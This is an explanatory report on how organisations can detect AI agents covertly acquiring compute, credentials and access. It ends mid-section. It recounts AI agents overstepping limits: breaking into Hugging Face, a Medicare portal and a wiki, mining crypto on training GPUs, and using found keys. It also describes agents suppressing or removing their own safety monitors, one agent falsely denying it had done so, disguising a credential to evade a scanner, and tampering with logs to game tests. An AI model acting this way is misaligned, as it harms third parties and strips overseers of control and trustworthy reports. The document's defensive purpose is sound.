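# Detecting covert resource acquisition by AI agents in normal traffic

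## What covert resource acquisition is and why it resembles ordinary work

An AI agent is an AI model that works through a task by calling tools and services, with little or no human approval of each step. Companies use agents to write and test software, analyse data and manage cloud systems. This work can require computing power, credentials for other systems, accounts with outside services and sometimes a second agent to share the tasks. Resource acquisition is any action that gives an agent one of these resources that it did not already have. Most acquisitions are welcome. An acquisition is covert when the people responsible for the agent did not intend it and it was not apparent to them at the time. This can happen without the agent hiding anything, either because nobody was looking or because the acquisition looked like ordinary work.

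### How an agent acts, and what records it leaves

A language model on its own only produces text. To act, it writes a tool call, a request in a fixed format that names a tool and the values to pass to it. The software around the model runs the tool and returns the result as text, and the model continues from there. The full sequence of an agent's steps on one task is called a session, or trajectory. Many tools do little more than call an application programming interface (API), the set of requests that a service accepts from other programs. Cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Google Cloud rent out computing through APIs, so an agent can start one machine with a request of a few lines, or fifty by changing one number in that request.

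Before honouring a request, the provider checks the caller's credential, which is a password, key or token that lets its holder act on a system. The check confirms that the caller has the credential, but not how the caller got it. Each credential belongs to an identity with a list of permissions. Programs usually have their own identities, called service accounts, so that no employee's personal login has to be stored in a script. Several programs or agents often share one service account. Permissions also come in bundles called roles, which can be assigned to machines as well as people. Any program running on a machine can use the permissions of the machine's role, so an agent that starts a machine may gain both computing power and new permissions in a single call.

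All this leaves traces in up to four places. The control-plane log is the cloud provider's record of calls that create, change or delete machines, identities and permissions. An entry typically gives the time, the identity behind the credential, the operation, its settings and whether it succeeded. Network logs show which machines exchanged data with which addresses, and how much, but usually not the content. Billing records show what each project spent, often hours later and in totals too coarse to trace to a single call. The agent's own session log is the most detailed, and the only one that gives direct evidence of why a call was made. It contains the instructions, every tool call and result and, if the developer keeps it, the model's written reasoning.

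Outsiders see very little of this. For *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 practitioners about detecting AI systems that operate outside human control. They concluded that many of the most diagnostic traces, including internal API logs, are proprietary. Public sources and billing anomalies can provide some further evidence, but the organisation that runs the agent is by far the best placed to notice what the agent has acquired, if someone there brings the records together.

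### One machine, three ways of getting it

Suppose a software team asks an agent to build a program from its source code and run the tests. Partway through, the agent calls the cloud provider's API and creates one mid-sized machine.

The agent may have started a bigger machine because the build had run out of memory, which makes it a needed machine. Or it may have started a surplus machine after the build had finished, to pursue a side problem that nobody had raised. Its service account had permission to create the machine, but the task did not call for one. In a third case, the found credential, the service account has no permission to create machines, and the agent makes the call with another team's key that it came across in a configuration file.

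| Record | Needed machine | Surplus machine | Found credential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation in the control-plane log | Create one machine | Create one machine | Create one machine |
| Caller in the control-plane log | The agent's service account | The agent's service account | Another team's service account |
| Provider's permission check | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| Who pays | The agent's team | The agent's team | The other team |
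| Session log just before the call | Build fails for lack of memory | Build has succeeded | Agent reads a key from a file |

The control-plane entries for the needed machine and the surplus machine can be identical except for the time and the machine's serial number. The agent does not have to be clever for this to happen, and reading the entries more carefully will not distinguish them, because they do not record whether the task required the machine. Using the found credential changes one field, the caller, but the entry is still valid, and the other team's account may create machines every day. The entry looks strange only to someone who can connect it with the agent, perhaps through the network address the call came from.

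Two identical calls can also give an agent different levels of access, as Zhu and Wang show in *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026). The same authorised request may return a machine with a narrow, read-only role or one attached to a much broader identity, while the transaction record stays the same. They prove that a monitor limited to evidence about the transaction cannot soundly decide whether the agent should be allowed to use the result, because any fixed rule must treat situations with the same evidence alike. Cloud providers have partly addressed this. AWS separates permission to launch a machine from permission to give it a particular role, and Google Cloud requires a separate permission to attach a service account to a resource. These rules limit what a machine can do once it exists, but they don't prevent an agent from acquiring a surplus machine when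 all the permissions are in order.

An agent's spending is also a poor guide to what it has acquired. In one of Zhu and Wang's examples, an agent enrols four free workers under four aliases when its task allowed for one. In another, a credential still works after its purchase is refunded.

One recorded case resembles an agent using a credential it has found. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that on June 26, 2026, an internal OpenAI research model was updating a cryptocurrency trading app and needed to pay fees on Sepolia, a practice network for the Ethereum currency. After failing to get free tokens, the model used a funded wallet without permission. The tokens had little real-world value, but the model had no authority to collect or spend them. A payment with a wallet's valid signature looks the same on the network no matter who made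 it.

### Overreach by an agent, theft with an agent

Criminals also use agents to obtain computing power, and their activity can appear in the same logs. Markovic (2026), in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense*, reported in October on one such agent, which the security company Symantec had found over the summer. Symantec had set up a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service. The attackers took it for a real model and sent it their agent's full instructions, which were to find new targets, steal databases and credentials, and install software that mines cryptocurrency, for up to 100,000 steps without human approval. Symantec classes this as "LLMjacking", the theft of access to someone else's large language model. The model's owner pays to run it, while the attackers stay anonymous and avoid the account bans a provider would impose. The decoy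 logged more than 127,000 outside requests, most of them reconnaissance, attempts with stolen keys or probes for exposed configuration files. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) describes related activity seen by Microsoft's security researchers, including attacks on exposed AI systems that involve harvesting credentials and mining cryptocurrency.

The criminals' agent did what its operators wanted, and only the victim didn't know what it was for. When an agent acquires a surplus machine or uses a credential it found, it belongs to the organisation that suffers the loss. That organisation gave it a legitimate task and most of its access, but nobody asked for the acquisition. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) makes much the same distinction between people who deliberately release self-replicating agents and agents that replicate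 on their own initiative.

Bollinger and colleagues further divide the unintended cases into agents that escape their environment and gather resources by themselves, and agents that an institution has legitimately deployed but that exceed their intended limits. They argue that the deployed agent needs only capabilities that already exist, and they make it the nearer-term priority for detection. The build agent is of this second kind and never escapes its environment.

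A defender may not know at first whether an alert was caused by an outsider with a stolen key or by the company's own agent with a key it found, because both produce much the same control-plane entry. The two cases need quite different responses, since the steps that lock out an outsider would leave the company's agent in place.

### Why an agent would take what nobody gave it

On present evidence, AI agents acquire resources covertly mostly to finish a task or to score well on it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents left a test environment and broke into systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents were looking for the test's answers online, and OpenAI, after investigating, described their actions as a by-product of trying to solve the test. This is reward hacking, which means finding an unintended route to an outcome that earns reward. Impossible tasks made it worse,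 because an agent that keeps working on a task it cannot do will sooner or later try things outside the task. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and those 198 accounted for 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised.

Anthropic found something similar when it examined cybersecurity incidents involving its own model, Claude, and used the word "recklessness" for a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has looked across companies. Its *Progress Report* (2026), covering March to June, found that agents routinely overreached on hard tasks to finish them or to appear to have finished. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent took egregious action to gain long-term power.

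*The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* quotes the cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward on the Hugging Face break-in: "It was asked to do something, and it did it" (Stokel-Walker, 2026). That is fair, but it doesn't cover every case. Scientific American reported on tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in which some agents went beyond their instructions even when they could have completed the task as intended. Some also left behind accounts and materials that later agents could reuse. A leftover account is a resource that remains after the task ends, whatever the reason for creating it.

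Agents can conceal what they do even when they have no grand plan. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against the user's intention. METR scores each case for overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its scope) and deception (the steps it took to avoid detection or conceal its actions). Twenty-five cases involve some of both, and in five of the 44 the agent did things that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the logs. The list depends heavily on what companies choose to publish, and METR says it cannot rule out much more severe cases that went unreported or unnoticed.

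An agent's motive matters less for monitoring than one might expect, because a key taken to pass a test opens the same systems as a key taken for a worse purpose. A detector that flags only signs of hostile intent will also miss a surplus machine that an agent acquired without such intent.

### Resources as one stage of autonomous replication

Much of the research on agents acquiring resources comes from a larger worry that a model might copy itself onto machines outside anyone's control and keep running there. AISI's RepliBench tests track the abilities this would take, divided into stages: obtaining the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), obtaining computing power, replicating onto it, and persisting there. The tasks include buying computing power from a cloud provider and passing the identity checks that financial services require.

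The published scores are from 2025 and are now out of date. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published that December, gives results on 11 of the 20 RepliBench tasks. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time; by summer 2025 two models had passed 60 per cent. Models did best at the early stages, obtaining computing power and money, and struggled to replicate onto machines and keep access to them. The tasks were simplified versions of the real actions. According to AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, even a perfect score would not necessarily mean that a model could replicate itself, or that it would try to unprompted.

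In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) judged that models could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to get cloud computing. That was reasonable for agents opening their own accounts, but an agent with somebody else's valid key has no identity check to pass. In the July incident, OpenAI's agents used credentials that other people had left exposed on the internet. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) looked at "rogue deployments", sets of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that agents inside the leading AI companies could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not make them highly robust, and it expected that robustness to grow substantially within months.

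*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, a review from October 2026, still rates the evidence on autonomous replication as speculative and conflicting. It weighs two 2025 studies with opposing results, neither of which shows a model replicating without human help through a realistic series of obstacles. The review argues that completing the component tasks separately falls far short of completing them all in sequence.

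People who monitor a company's agents don't need to settle that argument. The tested models were strongest at the stage of obtaining resources, and a surplus machine or a found credential can cost money or expose data even if the agent never reaches the later stages.

### How to score a detector

Three measures describe how well a monitor performs. The detection rate is the share of covert acquisitions that raise an alarm. The false alarm rate is the share of innocent events that raise one. Precision is the share of alarms that are real, and it most directly affects the person answering them. Precision depends on both rates and on the base rate, which is the share of all monitored events that are covert acquisitions. When the base rate is very low, even a small false alarm rate can make most alarms false, because innocent events vastly outnumber real acquisitions.

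The build agent shows how the measures conflict. A detector that reads only the control-plane log must treat identical entries the same way. It can't flag the surplus machine without also flagging every needed machine with a matching entry, so avoiding those false alarms means missing the surplus machine. Moving the alarm threshold only changes which error it makes. To reduce both errors, the detector also needs a record that connects the machine to the task.

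## How agents were caught in the reported cases

Companies have published a small number of cases in which an agent obtained credentials, computing power or access that nobody meant it to have. In most of them, the call that obtained the resource didn't set off an alarm. People found out later from a network alert, a crashed server, a victim's own monitoring or a search through old sessions. The fullest account is the technical report on the Hugging Face break-in that OpenAI published in August 2026. It gives the times of many events to the minute and includes warnings that reached the company weeks before the break-in.

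### OpenAI's signals from May to July

The agents in that case worked in sandboxes, closed environments that OpenAI had cut off from the open internet. They could get software packages from one shared internal store, a product named Artifactory, and OpenAI had given them all the same credential for it. In mid-May, agents began leaving notes for each other in the store. The credential already let them read and write files, so they didn't have to break anything. In the store's access records, this would have looked like permitted activity under a single identity.

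An internal OpenAI team was the first to notice something wrong. Around May 26, it saw an agent using the improvised message board and accessing the internet without permission. The same day, other agents found six Hugging Face user tokens that people had left exposed online. They used the tokens to create a repository and run a small relay program on Hugging Face's hosting service. This gave them other people's credentials and a little of another company's computing power. OpenAI has found no evidence linking this to the July intrusion. Its report doesn't describe any action taken in response to what the team saw.

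On the evening of June 26, agents obtained an administrator's credential for the package store, and within half an hour they had created two administrator accounts. The next day, a monitoring tool raised an alert for a port sweep, not for the credential or the new accounts. In a port sweep, a program tries many network connections in turn to see which services answer. Responders traced the sweep to ExploitGym, the hacking test that the agents were taking. They also saw that the agents were using the store as a message board and to reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that the run could continue.

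The tool raised an alert within a day, and the responders understood much of what it showed. OpenAI doesn't say why the responders let the run continue. But port sweeps are not surprising during a test of hacking skill, and they might have handled the same alert differently if it had been about an accounting agent.

The agents' traffic overloaded the store, which stopped working late on July 4. Responders investigated after an alert on July 5 and found an unauthorised account and other signs that somebody had administrator control. The agents' accounts were nine days old by then. OpenAI lists no alarm for their creation, and agents that put less load on the store might have kept the accounts longer. Responders took the store offline, revoked the agents' credentials and removed the shared credential from new work. But the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know of the message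 board or see why it mattered, and the tests resumed on July 7.

Agents regained internet access a few minutes after midnight UTC on July 8. By July 10 they had a leaked credential for another company's storage service, control of a customer's computing environment hosted by the cloud company Modal, and 14 Hugging Face user credentials with write access to the platform. Between July 11 and 13 they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and collected credentials for its private network, cloud accounts, code and internal messaging. OpenAI's timeline lists no OpenAI alert between July 5 and July 19.

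At 12:03 UTC on July 19, OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual identity-related API calls made through roles associated with the package store. This was eleven days after the July 8 start and three days after Hugging Face had made the break-in public. The alert concerned attacks that agents were by then making on OpenAI's own infrastructure, which OpenAI says played no part in the Hugging Face compromise. Nobody saw a connection until July 20, when staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them.

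Of the four signals, only the July 19 alert came from records of who was using which permissions. In the hours after it fired, agents read 956 secrets from OpenAI's cloud store of credentials, including some for the monitoring tool's sensors, and created another administrator account. Responders began stopping the test runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours after the alert.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded from the technical report that OpenAI had missed and failed to act on several warnings. The details of those warnings come largely from OpenAI's own account. Two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigated, but Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI asked them to look only at events from July 7 to 13. All four signals fall outside those dates.

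*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents, each in a separate sandbox, used the unsanctioned message board during the week studied. Some agents also tried to tamper with logs to trick the program that scored the test. According to OpenAI, none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors read, and there was little sign of agents trying to fool human reviewers.

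OpenAI has since extended its monitoring of agents' written reasoning, and says its current system would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, because the agents often wrote explicitly about what they were doing. But OpenAI already knew the outcome when it made this judgement, and it does not report how often the system would raise false alarms. A page would also not have been enough if the person answering it had made the same decision as the staff on June 27.

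### What Hugging Face could see

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did, but did not know whose agents were behind it. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a detection system that gathers security records from across the company and uses a language model to separate real signals from daily noise. The company says it found the compromise by correlating several signals. The agents first extracted credentials from a production server early on Saturday, July 11, and moved through the company's clusters over the weekend. The disclosure, dated Thursday, July 16, places the detection "earlier this week", so detection took at most about five days. Hugging Face also announced an improved alert that reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, so the weekend may have slowed its response.

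The Decoder, citing Hugging Face's forensic analysis, put the total at roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, or about one every twelve seconds. That was plenty of activity for a detection system to correlate. An agent that used one found key to start one machine would produce far less.

Hugging Face treated the intruder as an outside attacker, which was correct from its position, and reported the matter to law enforcement. It could see what the agents did to its servers but not the sessions in which they had decided to do it. OpenAI had the sessions but no alert pointing to Hugging Face. On July 17 it contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, citing people familiar with the investigation, reported that OpenAI noticed its agent's role only well after the threat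 had been contained and the FBI alerted.

### ROME and the mining traffic

*Let It Flow* (2025), the technical report on Alibaba's open-source agent model ROME, describes an earlier case. The developers trained ROME partly by reinforcement learning, letting it attempt tasks with real tools and rewarding it for success. Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of policy violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach internal systems and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining.

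The developers first took the firewall violations for an ordinary security incident, such as a misconfigured network or an intruder. But the violations recurred at irregular intervals across several training runs. The developers compared the firewall's timestamps with their training records and found that the odd traffic consistently coincided with particular episodes in which the agent was calling tools and running code. The model's logs recorded the agent starting the steps that led to the traffic.

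By this account, the agent had used some of the GPUs provided for training to do mining. It had also opened a connection through which an outside machine could get in. Neither was part of any task it had been given. The mining would have been hard to find in a control-plane log, because the GPUs were already there for the training job and only their use had changed. It took computing power away from training and raised costs, but the developers say their first signal came from network security rather than the training curves.

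The account omits the date, the amount of GPU time used, the interval between the start of the mining and the first alert, and who stood to receive the mined currency. The match between timestamps and training episodes makes an independent intruder unlikely, but it is weaker evidence about the agent's part in the mining. An agent that installed a tampered software package could set off similar traffic, and the account does not explain how the developers ruled this out. They describe the behaviour as a side effect of tool use under reinforcement learning. That is a reasonable interpretation of the logs, but it is not an independent one, because the developers trained the model.

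### Pods that the monitor missed

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that can work unattended for very long periods. OpenAI gave it to staff for limited use, saw it work around restrictions, and paused access. OpenAI then built a monitor that reviews a whole session as it develops and can pause the session. To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved.

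OpenAI caught considerably more of the unwanted actions with the new safeguards than before, though it gives no numbers. In one case it missed, which involved computing power, the model found that a resource that had been running was gone and went looking for it. It logged in to other running pods (units of computing on a shared cluster) in the namespace, or section of the cluster, of the employee it was working for. It also tried and failed to enter other employees' pods. OpenAI saw no good reason for any of these actions and judged them low-severity.

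That seems fair as a measure of harm, but the miss is still troubling for anyone who wants to detect resource acquisition, because the agent used access that already worked to reach extra machines in a part of the cluster where its owner was normally active. The attempts on colleagues' pods should have been easier to spot, since systems commonly log refused logins. OpenAI notes that a replayed session doesn't always repeat the original behaviour, so a small set of replays can't show how often the monitor would miss a step like this one.

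In another session, the same model was open about evading a control. After a scanner blocked it from using a credential, it disguised the credential and said, both in its reasoning and in comments to the user, that it was doing so to get around the scanner. The scanner looked only for the credential in its usual form, but anyone reading the session would have seen what the model intended.

### Cases found in old records or by outsiders

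On June 19, 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government said the agent had accessed both public and non-public files (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). The agent had first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health body. It then found a way to run commands on the Medicare server without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent took credentials or kept its access, so the resource it acquired was brief use of someone else's server.

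Nobody seems to have noticed the breach at the time. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the dates from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI's security team reviewed billions of past training and test runs and had recorded the breach by August 12, up to 54 days after it happened. On September 10 OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public. Agency staff found the email the next afternoon during a daily check of the inbox, twelve weeks after the breach. A monitor for misused credentials would have missed the agent, because it used no credentials. To detect the breach, the agency would have had to notice unusual requests to a public reporting service between about four and five in the morning.

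In another case, outside researchers revealed that OpenAI agents had taken over DseWiki, a German-language coding forum, and made more than 15,000 publicly visible edits, with activity going back to mid-May. According to Fortune (2026), the agents used the site to share tips on cheating in their tests. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* cites a Reuters report that the company had learned of the problem weeks earlier and kept it quiet. OpenAI replied that it had not disclosed the case because it resembled others it had already shared. Fortune noted that the company did not say when it had found out, so the public can't tell how long detection took.

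Anthropic has also disclosed unauthorised access by its models. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) groups Anthropic's disclosures with those of OpenAI, Meta and British government researchers. In these incidents, models being tested on their hacking skills left the test area and broke into other companies' networks, using tricks such as impersonating people.

OpenAI has described further incidents during outside evaluators' tests of its models. In one, AISI had given agents internet access so they could find their own tools, and had disabled the filters that normally block hacking activity. In such a test, an outgoing connection is not suspicious by itself, so the evaluator has to work out which of many permitted connections lead somewhere the agent should not go.

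### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

Two cases from October 2026 involve the monitoring itself. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) dates the first to October 3 and the discovery of the second to October 6. Both began as routine engineering work at OpenAI.

*OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (Zorz, 2026) describes how agents treated an instruction about one thing as permission for another. In the first case, a researcher asked an agent to collect employee feedback from Slack, a workplace chat service, and told it not to post there while searching. When a safety monitor stalled, the agent at first concluded that this rule did not apply to automatic safety alerts. It later changed course and had a second agent suppress them. The second agent emptied the alerts' recipient lists, so the monitor kept recording its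 findings but no longer notified anyone.

In the second case, a user asked an agent to copy part of another program without changing the existing tools. A different agent had already told it never to disable the monitor. The first agent passed the work to a subagent with a looser version of that instruction, and the subagent removed the monitor. The copied program also came with a new test that required the monitor to be absent. When the user asked whether the monitor was gone, the agent falsely replied that it had not removed it. Only a check of the code could have given the user a reliable answer.

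OpenAI rated neither case at its highest severity, the only level that immediately pages the security team, and no automatic system stopped either run. The company does not yet have a satisfying explanation for the behaviour, which may reflect a failure to understand why monitoring matters or a tendency to evade monitoring.

Neither agent took a machine or a credential, but a related problem does involve resources. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that OpenAI had seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off. Zorz explains that the agent remained under observation, but the software it launched did not. The launch may then be the last event that monitoring records.

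### METR's catalogue and the cases nobody caught

METR catalogued 44 incidents from the first half of 2026 and inferred that routine monitoring could catch all of them if companies applied it, because none of the agents had effectively disabled a monitor or erased its logs. Later cases make this conclusion harder to maintain. The first October agent left the findings intact, so a person reviewing the records could still have found them, but the second agent's work removed the monitor entirely. The agents that attacked OpenAI's infrastructure on July 19 also obtained credentials for its monitoring sensors, although OpenAI doesn't report that they used them.

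METR took almost half of the catalogue's incidents (21 of 44) from Anthropic's system cards, the documents that accompany new models. Three came from an OpenAI blog post, and companies supplied two more anonymously. The other 18 came from METR's own tests, where staff picked the most interesting examples after a quick review of more than 100 cheating solutions. Anthropic's large share may be due more to its willingness to publish incidents than to how its models behave. The catalogue covers overreach in general, which for METR includes escaping sandboxes and getting round safeguards as well as acquiring or using unauthorised resources.

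A larger problem with any list of reported cases is that it includes only incidents that someone caught. As an illustration with invented numbers, since nobody knows the real ones, suppose agents make 100 covert acquisitions, 20 noisy and 80 quiet, and monitors catch 90 per cent of the noisy ones but only 5 per cent of the quiet ones. The monitors then catch 18 noisy acquisitions and 4 quiet ones, and miss the other 78. Someone reading only the published cases would find that about four in five were noisy, when the true share was one in five, and might think the monitors were doing well. The known cases do tend to be noisy, involving port sweeps, mining traffic, a crashed server and thousands of edits.

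The same bias affects the reported delays. They come only from cases that somebody eventually found, so the typical delay across all cases must be longer than the published ones suggest, and some cases are never found.

A retrospective review like the one that found the Medicare breach can partly correct for this. An organisation can roughly estimate its live detection rate by searching old sessions for covert acquisitions and checking how many triggered an alarm at the time. The estimate will be too high if the search and the live monitor rely on the same signs, because both will miss cases that lack them.

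None of these cases shows an agent doing routine work for an ordinary business, where both the agent's behaviour and the background traffic would be different. The Hugging Face and ROME agents were in testing or training, and the Medicare agent was an internal one without the safeguards of OpenAI's public models. The pod and October cases come from internal work at OpenAI. In preliminary experiments after the break-in, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise systems outside a test could fall to less than 1 per cent of the baseline when they ran with the instructions and software of its coding product. Covert acquisition may therefore be much rarer in business use than the test cases suggest. A port sweep would also be easier to notice in an office network than in a hacking test, but a single extra machine would not.

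### The cases side by side

The delays in the table run from the acquisition, or from the earliest related activity where the acquisition has no clear date.

| Case | What the agent obtained or changed | First signal | Who noticed | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's package store, June 2026 | Administrator credential and two accounts | Port-sweep alert; an unauthorised account came to light after an outage | OpenAI's responders | One day to the alert, nine to finding an account |
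| Hugging Face, July 2026 | User and production credentials, control of servers | Several security signals that an AI system correlated | Hugging Face | At most about five days; OpenAI made the link after nine |
| OpenAI's own infrastructure, July 2026 | Cloud credentials and administrator access | Alert on unusual identity-related API calls | OpenAI's monitoring tool | Eleven days after agents regained internet access |
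| ROME | GPU capacity for mining, an outside connection | Firewall alerts | Alibaba Cloud's firewall, then the developers | Not given |
| Long-running model | Access to other pods of its owner | None from the monitor on replay | OpenAI, when reviewing the replays | Not given |
| Medicare portal, June 2026 | Brief use of a government server | Retrospective review of old runs | OpenAI's security team | Up to 54 days |
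| DseWiki, from May 2026 | A public site as a message board | Unclear | OpenAI internally; outside researchers made it public | Unclear |
| Weakened monitoring, October 2026 | Alerts suppressed in one case, monitor removed in the other | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear; discovery of the second on October 6 |

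## Deciding what an agent may hold and checking it before use

A monitor can flag an acquisition as unauthorised only if somebody has written down what the agent may acquire. The permission list of the agent's service account is a start, but it covers everything the account may do for any task. For example, a build agent's account may have permission to create machines at any time, even when the current build doesn't need one. The security team needs a narrower record of what one agent may acquire for one task.

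### What the record has to contain

For the build agent, the record might look like this:

| Entry | Example | What a monitor can check with it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | A service account that no other agent or person uses | Whether this agent's credential made the call |
| Responsible person | The engineer who set the task | Whom to ask about an unexpected machine |
| Task | Build and test the next release | Which session the call should belong to |
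| Permitted resources | Machines that can read the source code and nothing else | Whether the resource is of a permitted kind, with permitted powers |
| Limits | One machine at a time, $30 in total | Whether the agent holds or spends too much |
| Expiry | When the tests finish, and at 6 pm at the latest | Whether the call came too late, or a resource has outlived its task |

The needed machine complies with every line. The surplus machine, which the agent started after the build had finished, breaks the expiry rule only because permission ends when the tests finish. It would pass if permission simply ended at 6 pm.

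Misuse is harder to detect when an agent creates a machine with a credential it found, because the provider's log lists another team's account as the caller. A monitor would then compare the call with that team's record, not the agent's. This comparison still exposes the misuse if the other team has a record and none of its open tasks allows a new machine. The records therefore need to cover every identity that can create machines, including those that people and ordinary programs use.

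With an expiry date, any resources the agent leaves behind, such as the reusable accounts from AISI's tests, also become unauthorised when the record expires, whatever the agent's reason for creating them.

Somebody has to write the record of what an agent may hold before the agent starts, and the agent must not be able to change it. In *Interagency AI agent guidance risks and best practices*, the law firm Reed Smith says companies should ban agents from modifying their own privileges. Without that ban, an agent could take a resource first and authorise it afterwards.

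### One identity for each agent

Suppose ten build agents share one service account and each may hold two machines, so the account may hold 20. If nine of the agents hold one machine each and the tenth holds eleven, the account is still within its limit, and the control-plane log shows only one caller. With separate identities, the tenth agent would exceed its own limit at its third machine.

Shared credentials also make it harder to respond. OpenAI's agents all used one credential for the package store, so no one could tell from the store's access records alone which agent had left a note there. Turning off a shared credential stops every agent that uses it, including those doing useful work. Heaton (2026) points out in *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own* that if each agent has its own account, a company that sees something odd can tell which agent did it and switch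 off only that one.

Giving each agent its own identity also helps detection. Cunningham (2026), in *AI Agents*, argues that each agent develops its own patterns of behaviour, which a company can monitor separately only if the agent has its own identity. Cunningham works for Darktrace, which sells that kind of monitoring, but the argument is sound. If ten agents with different jobs share an account, their combined activity is so varied that almost nothing one of them does will look unusual.

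A separate identity still shows only whose credential made a call. Haunted Lighthouse (2026), a consultancy, retells a scenario from government guidance in which a company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool the agent uses and inherits the agent's access. The attacker can then change contracts and approve payments, and the logs look legitimate because every action is recorded under a trusted identity. The same problem can arise inside the company if an agent finds and uses another agent's key.

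### What official guidance asks for

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on autonomous agents on August 20, 2026, after several incidents of unintended activity by AI models. *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the NCSC recommends giving each agent a distinct identity and only the credentials its task requires, and making those credentials short-lived where possible. The NCSC also wants a named person to be responsible for the agent's operation and organisations to be able to halt the agent at once.

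The NCSC uses the term "blast radius" for everything an agent could affect if something went wrong. It includes API keys, logged-in sessions, OAuth grants (permissions to act in another service on a user's behalf) and SSH keys, which give access to remote machines. This is a useful list when writing an authorisation record, because a session that is still logged in is easy to forget. Heaton adds that the blast radius covers what the agent can affect indirectly as well as directly. That makes it much larger for an agent that can start machines. If the agent may attach any role to a new machine, it can in effect use the permissions of all those roles.

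Heaton also describes the NCSC's four levels of network access. An agent at level 1 can reach the whole internet, at level 2 only a list of approved destinations, and at level 3 only the service that runs its model. At level 4 the model runs inside the sandbox and the agent has no outside access. Level 1 is risky even for an agent that only reads, because opening a web address can trigger a confirmation or a password reset. An agent that can read an inbox and open links may therefore be able to confirm a new account without write permission.

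Earlier NCSC guidance, from May 2026, deals more with people. DIGIT reports that a human must be accountable for the decision to deploy an agent and for the access it receives, and that organisations should define these roles before connecting the agent to real systems. New Business adds that the responsible people should have the power and the incentive to intervene. The incentive matters because an engineer with a release date to meet has a reason to let a questionable agent keep running. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports the principle of least privilege, which means giving an agent the minimum access it needs for the shortest time.

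*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), from the NCSC and five other government agencies, goes further and advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. An agent that can create machines and hold cloud credentials is hardly limited to such tasks. A company that uses one anyway depends more heavily on the other controls.

Most of this advice concerns what a company sets up before the agent starts work, as Cunningham also observes. It is sensible but fairly general, and it leaves the company to work out how to check a machine or key that the agent obtains halfway through a task.

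### Starting a machine and giving it an identity

AWS and Google Cloud check part of this when they receive the request. On AWS, giving a machine a role requires a separate permission, iam:PassRole, which an administrator can restrict to particular roles. AWS's *Grant permissions to attach an IAM role to an instance* warns that an asterisk in place of the role's name lets the caller attach any role in the account.

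Administrators can also let an agent attach any role whose name begins with certain text, such as "DevTeam". This is convenient, but if somebody later creates a powerful role with a matching name, the agent can attach it without any change to the agent's own permissions. On its security blog, AWS advises that the roles a user can attach should grant no more than the user already has, unless the user has full permissions anyway. Under that rule, an agent gains computing power from a new machine but no new access.

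According to Zhu and Wang, Google Cloud requires anyone attaching a service account to a resource to have permission to impersonate that account. An agent can therefore attach only service accounts it was already allowed to impersonate.

PassRole is a permission, not an operation, so the control-plane log contains no PassRole calls. A monitor has to read the role from the settings of the call that launched the machine. It also has to watch for later changes. AWS lets a caller with the right permissions replace the role on an existing machine, so a machine that started with read-only access may later have much more.

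The cloud rules don't determine how many machines a task needs, and they don't cover accounts with outside services or other agents that an agent recruits. To cover these gaps, a company needs a check that works the same way for every kind of resource.

### Six steps from proposal to activation

Zhu and Wang designed such a check. They put a broker, a program that makes requests on the agent's behalf, between the agent and the providers. The broker also keeps whatever the providers send back until a separate decision, called activation, allows the agent to use it. The authorisation record becomes a signed, machine-readable "envelope" that sets out the task, its permitted purposes and providers, its limits and how long it is valid. If the build agent wants a machine, the process goes like this:

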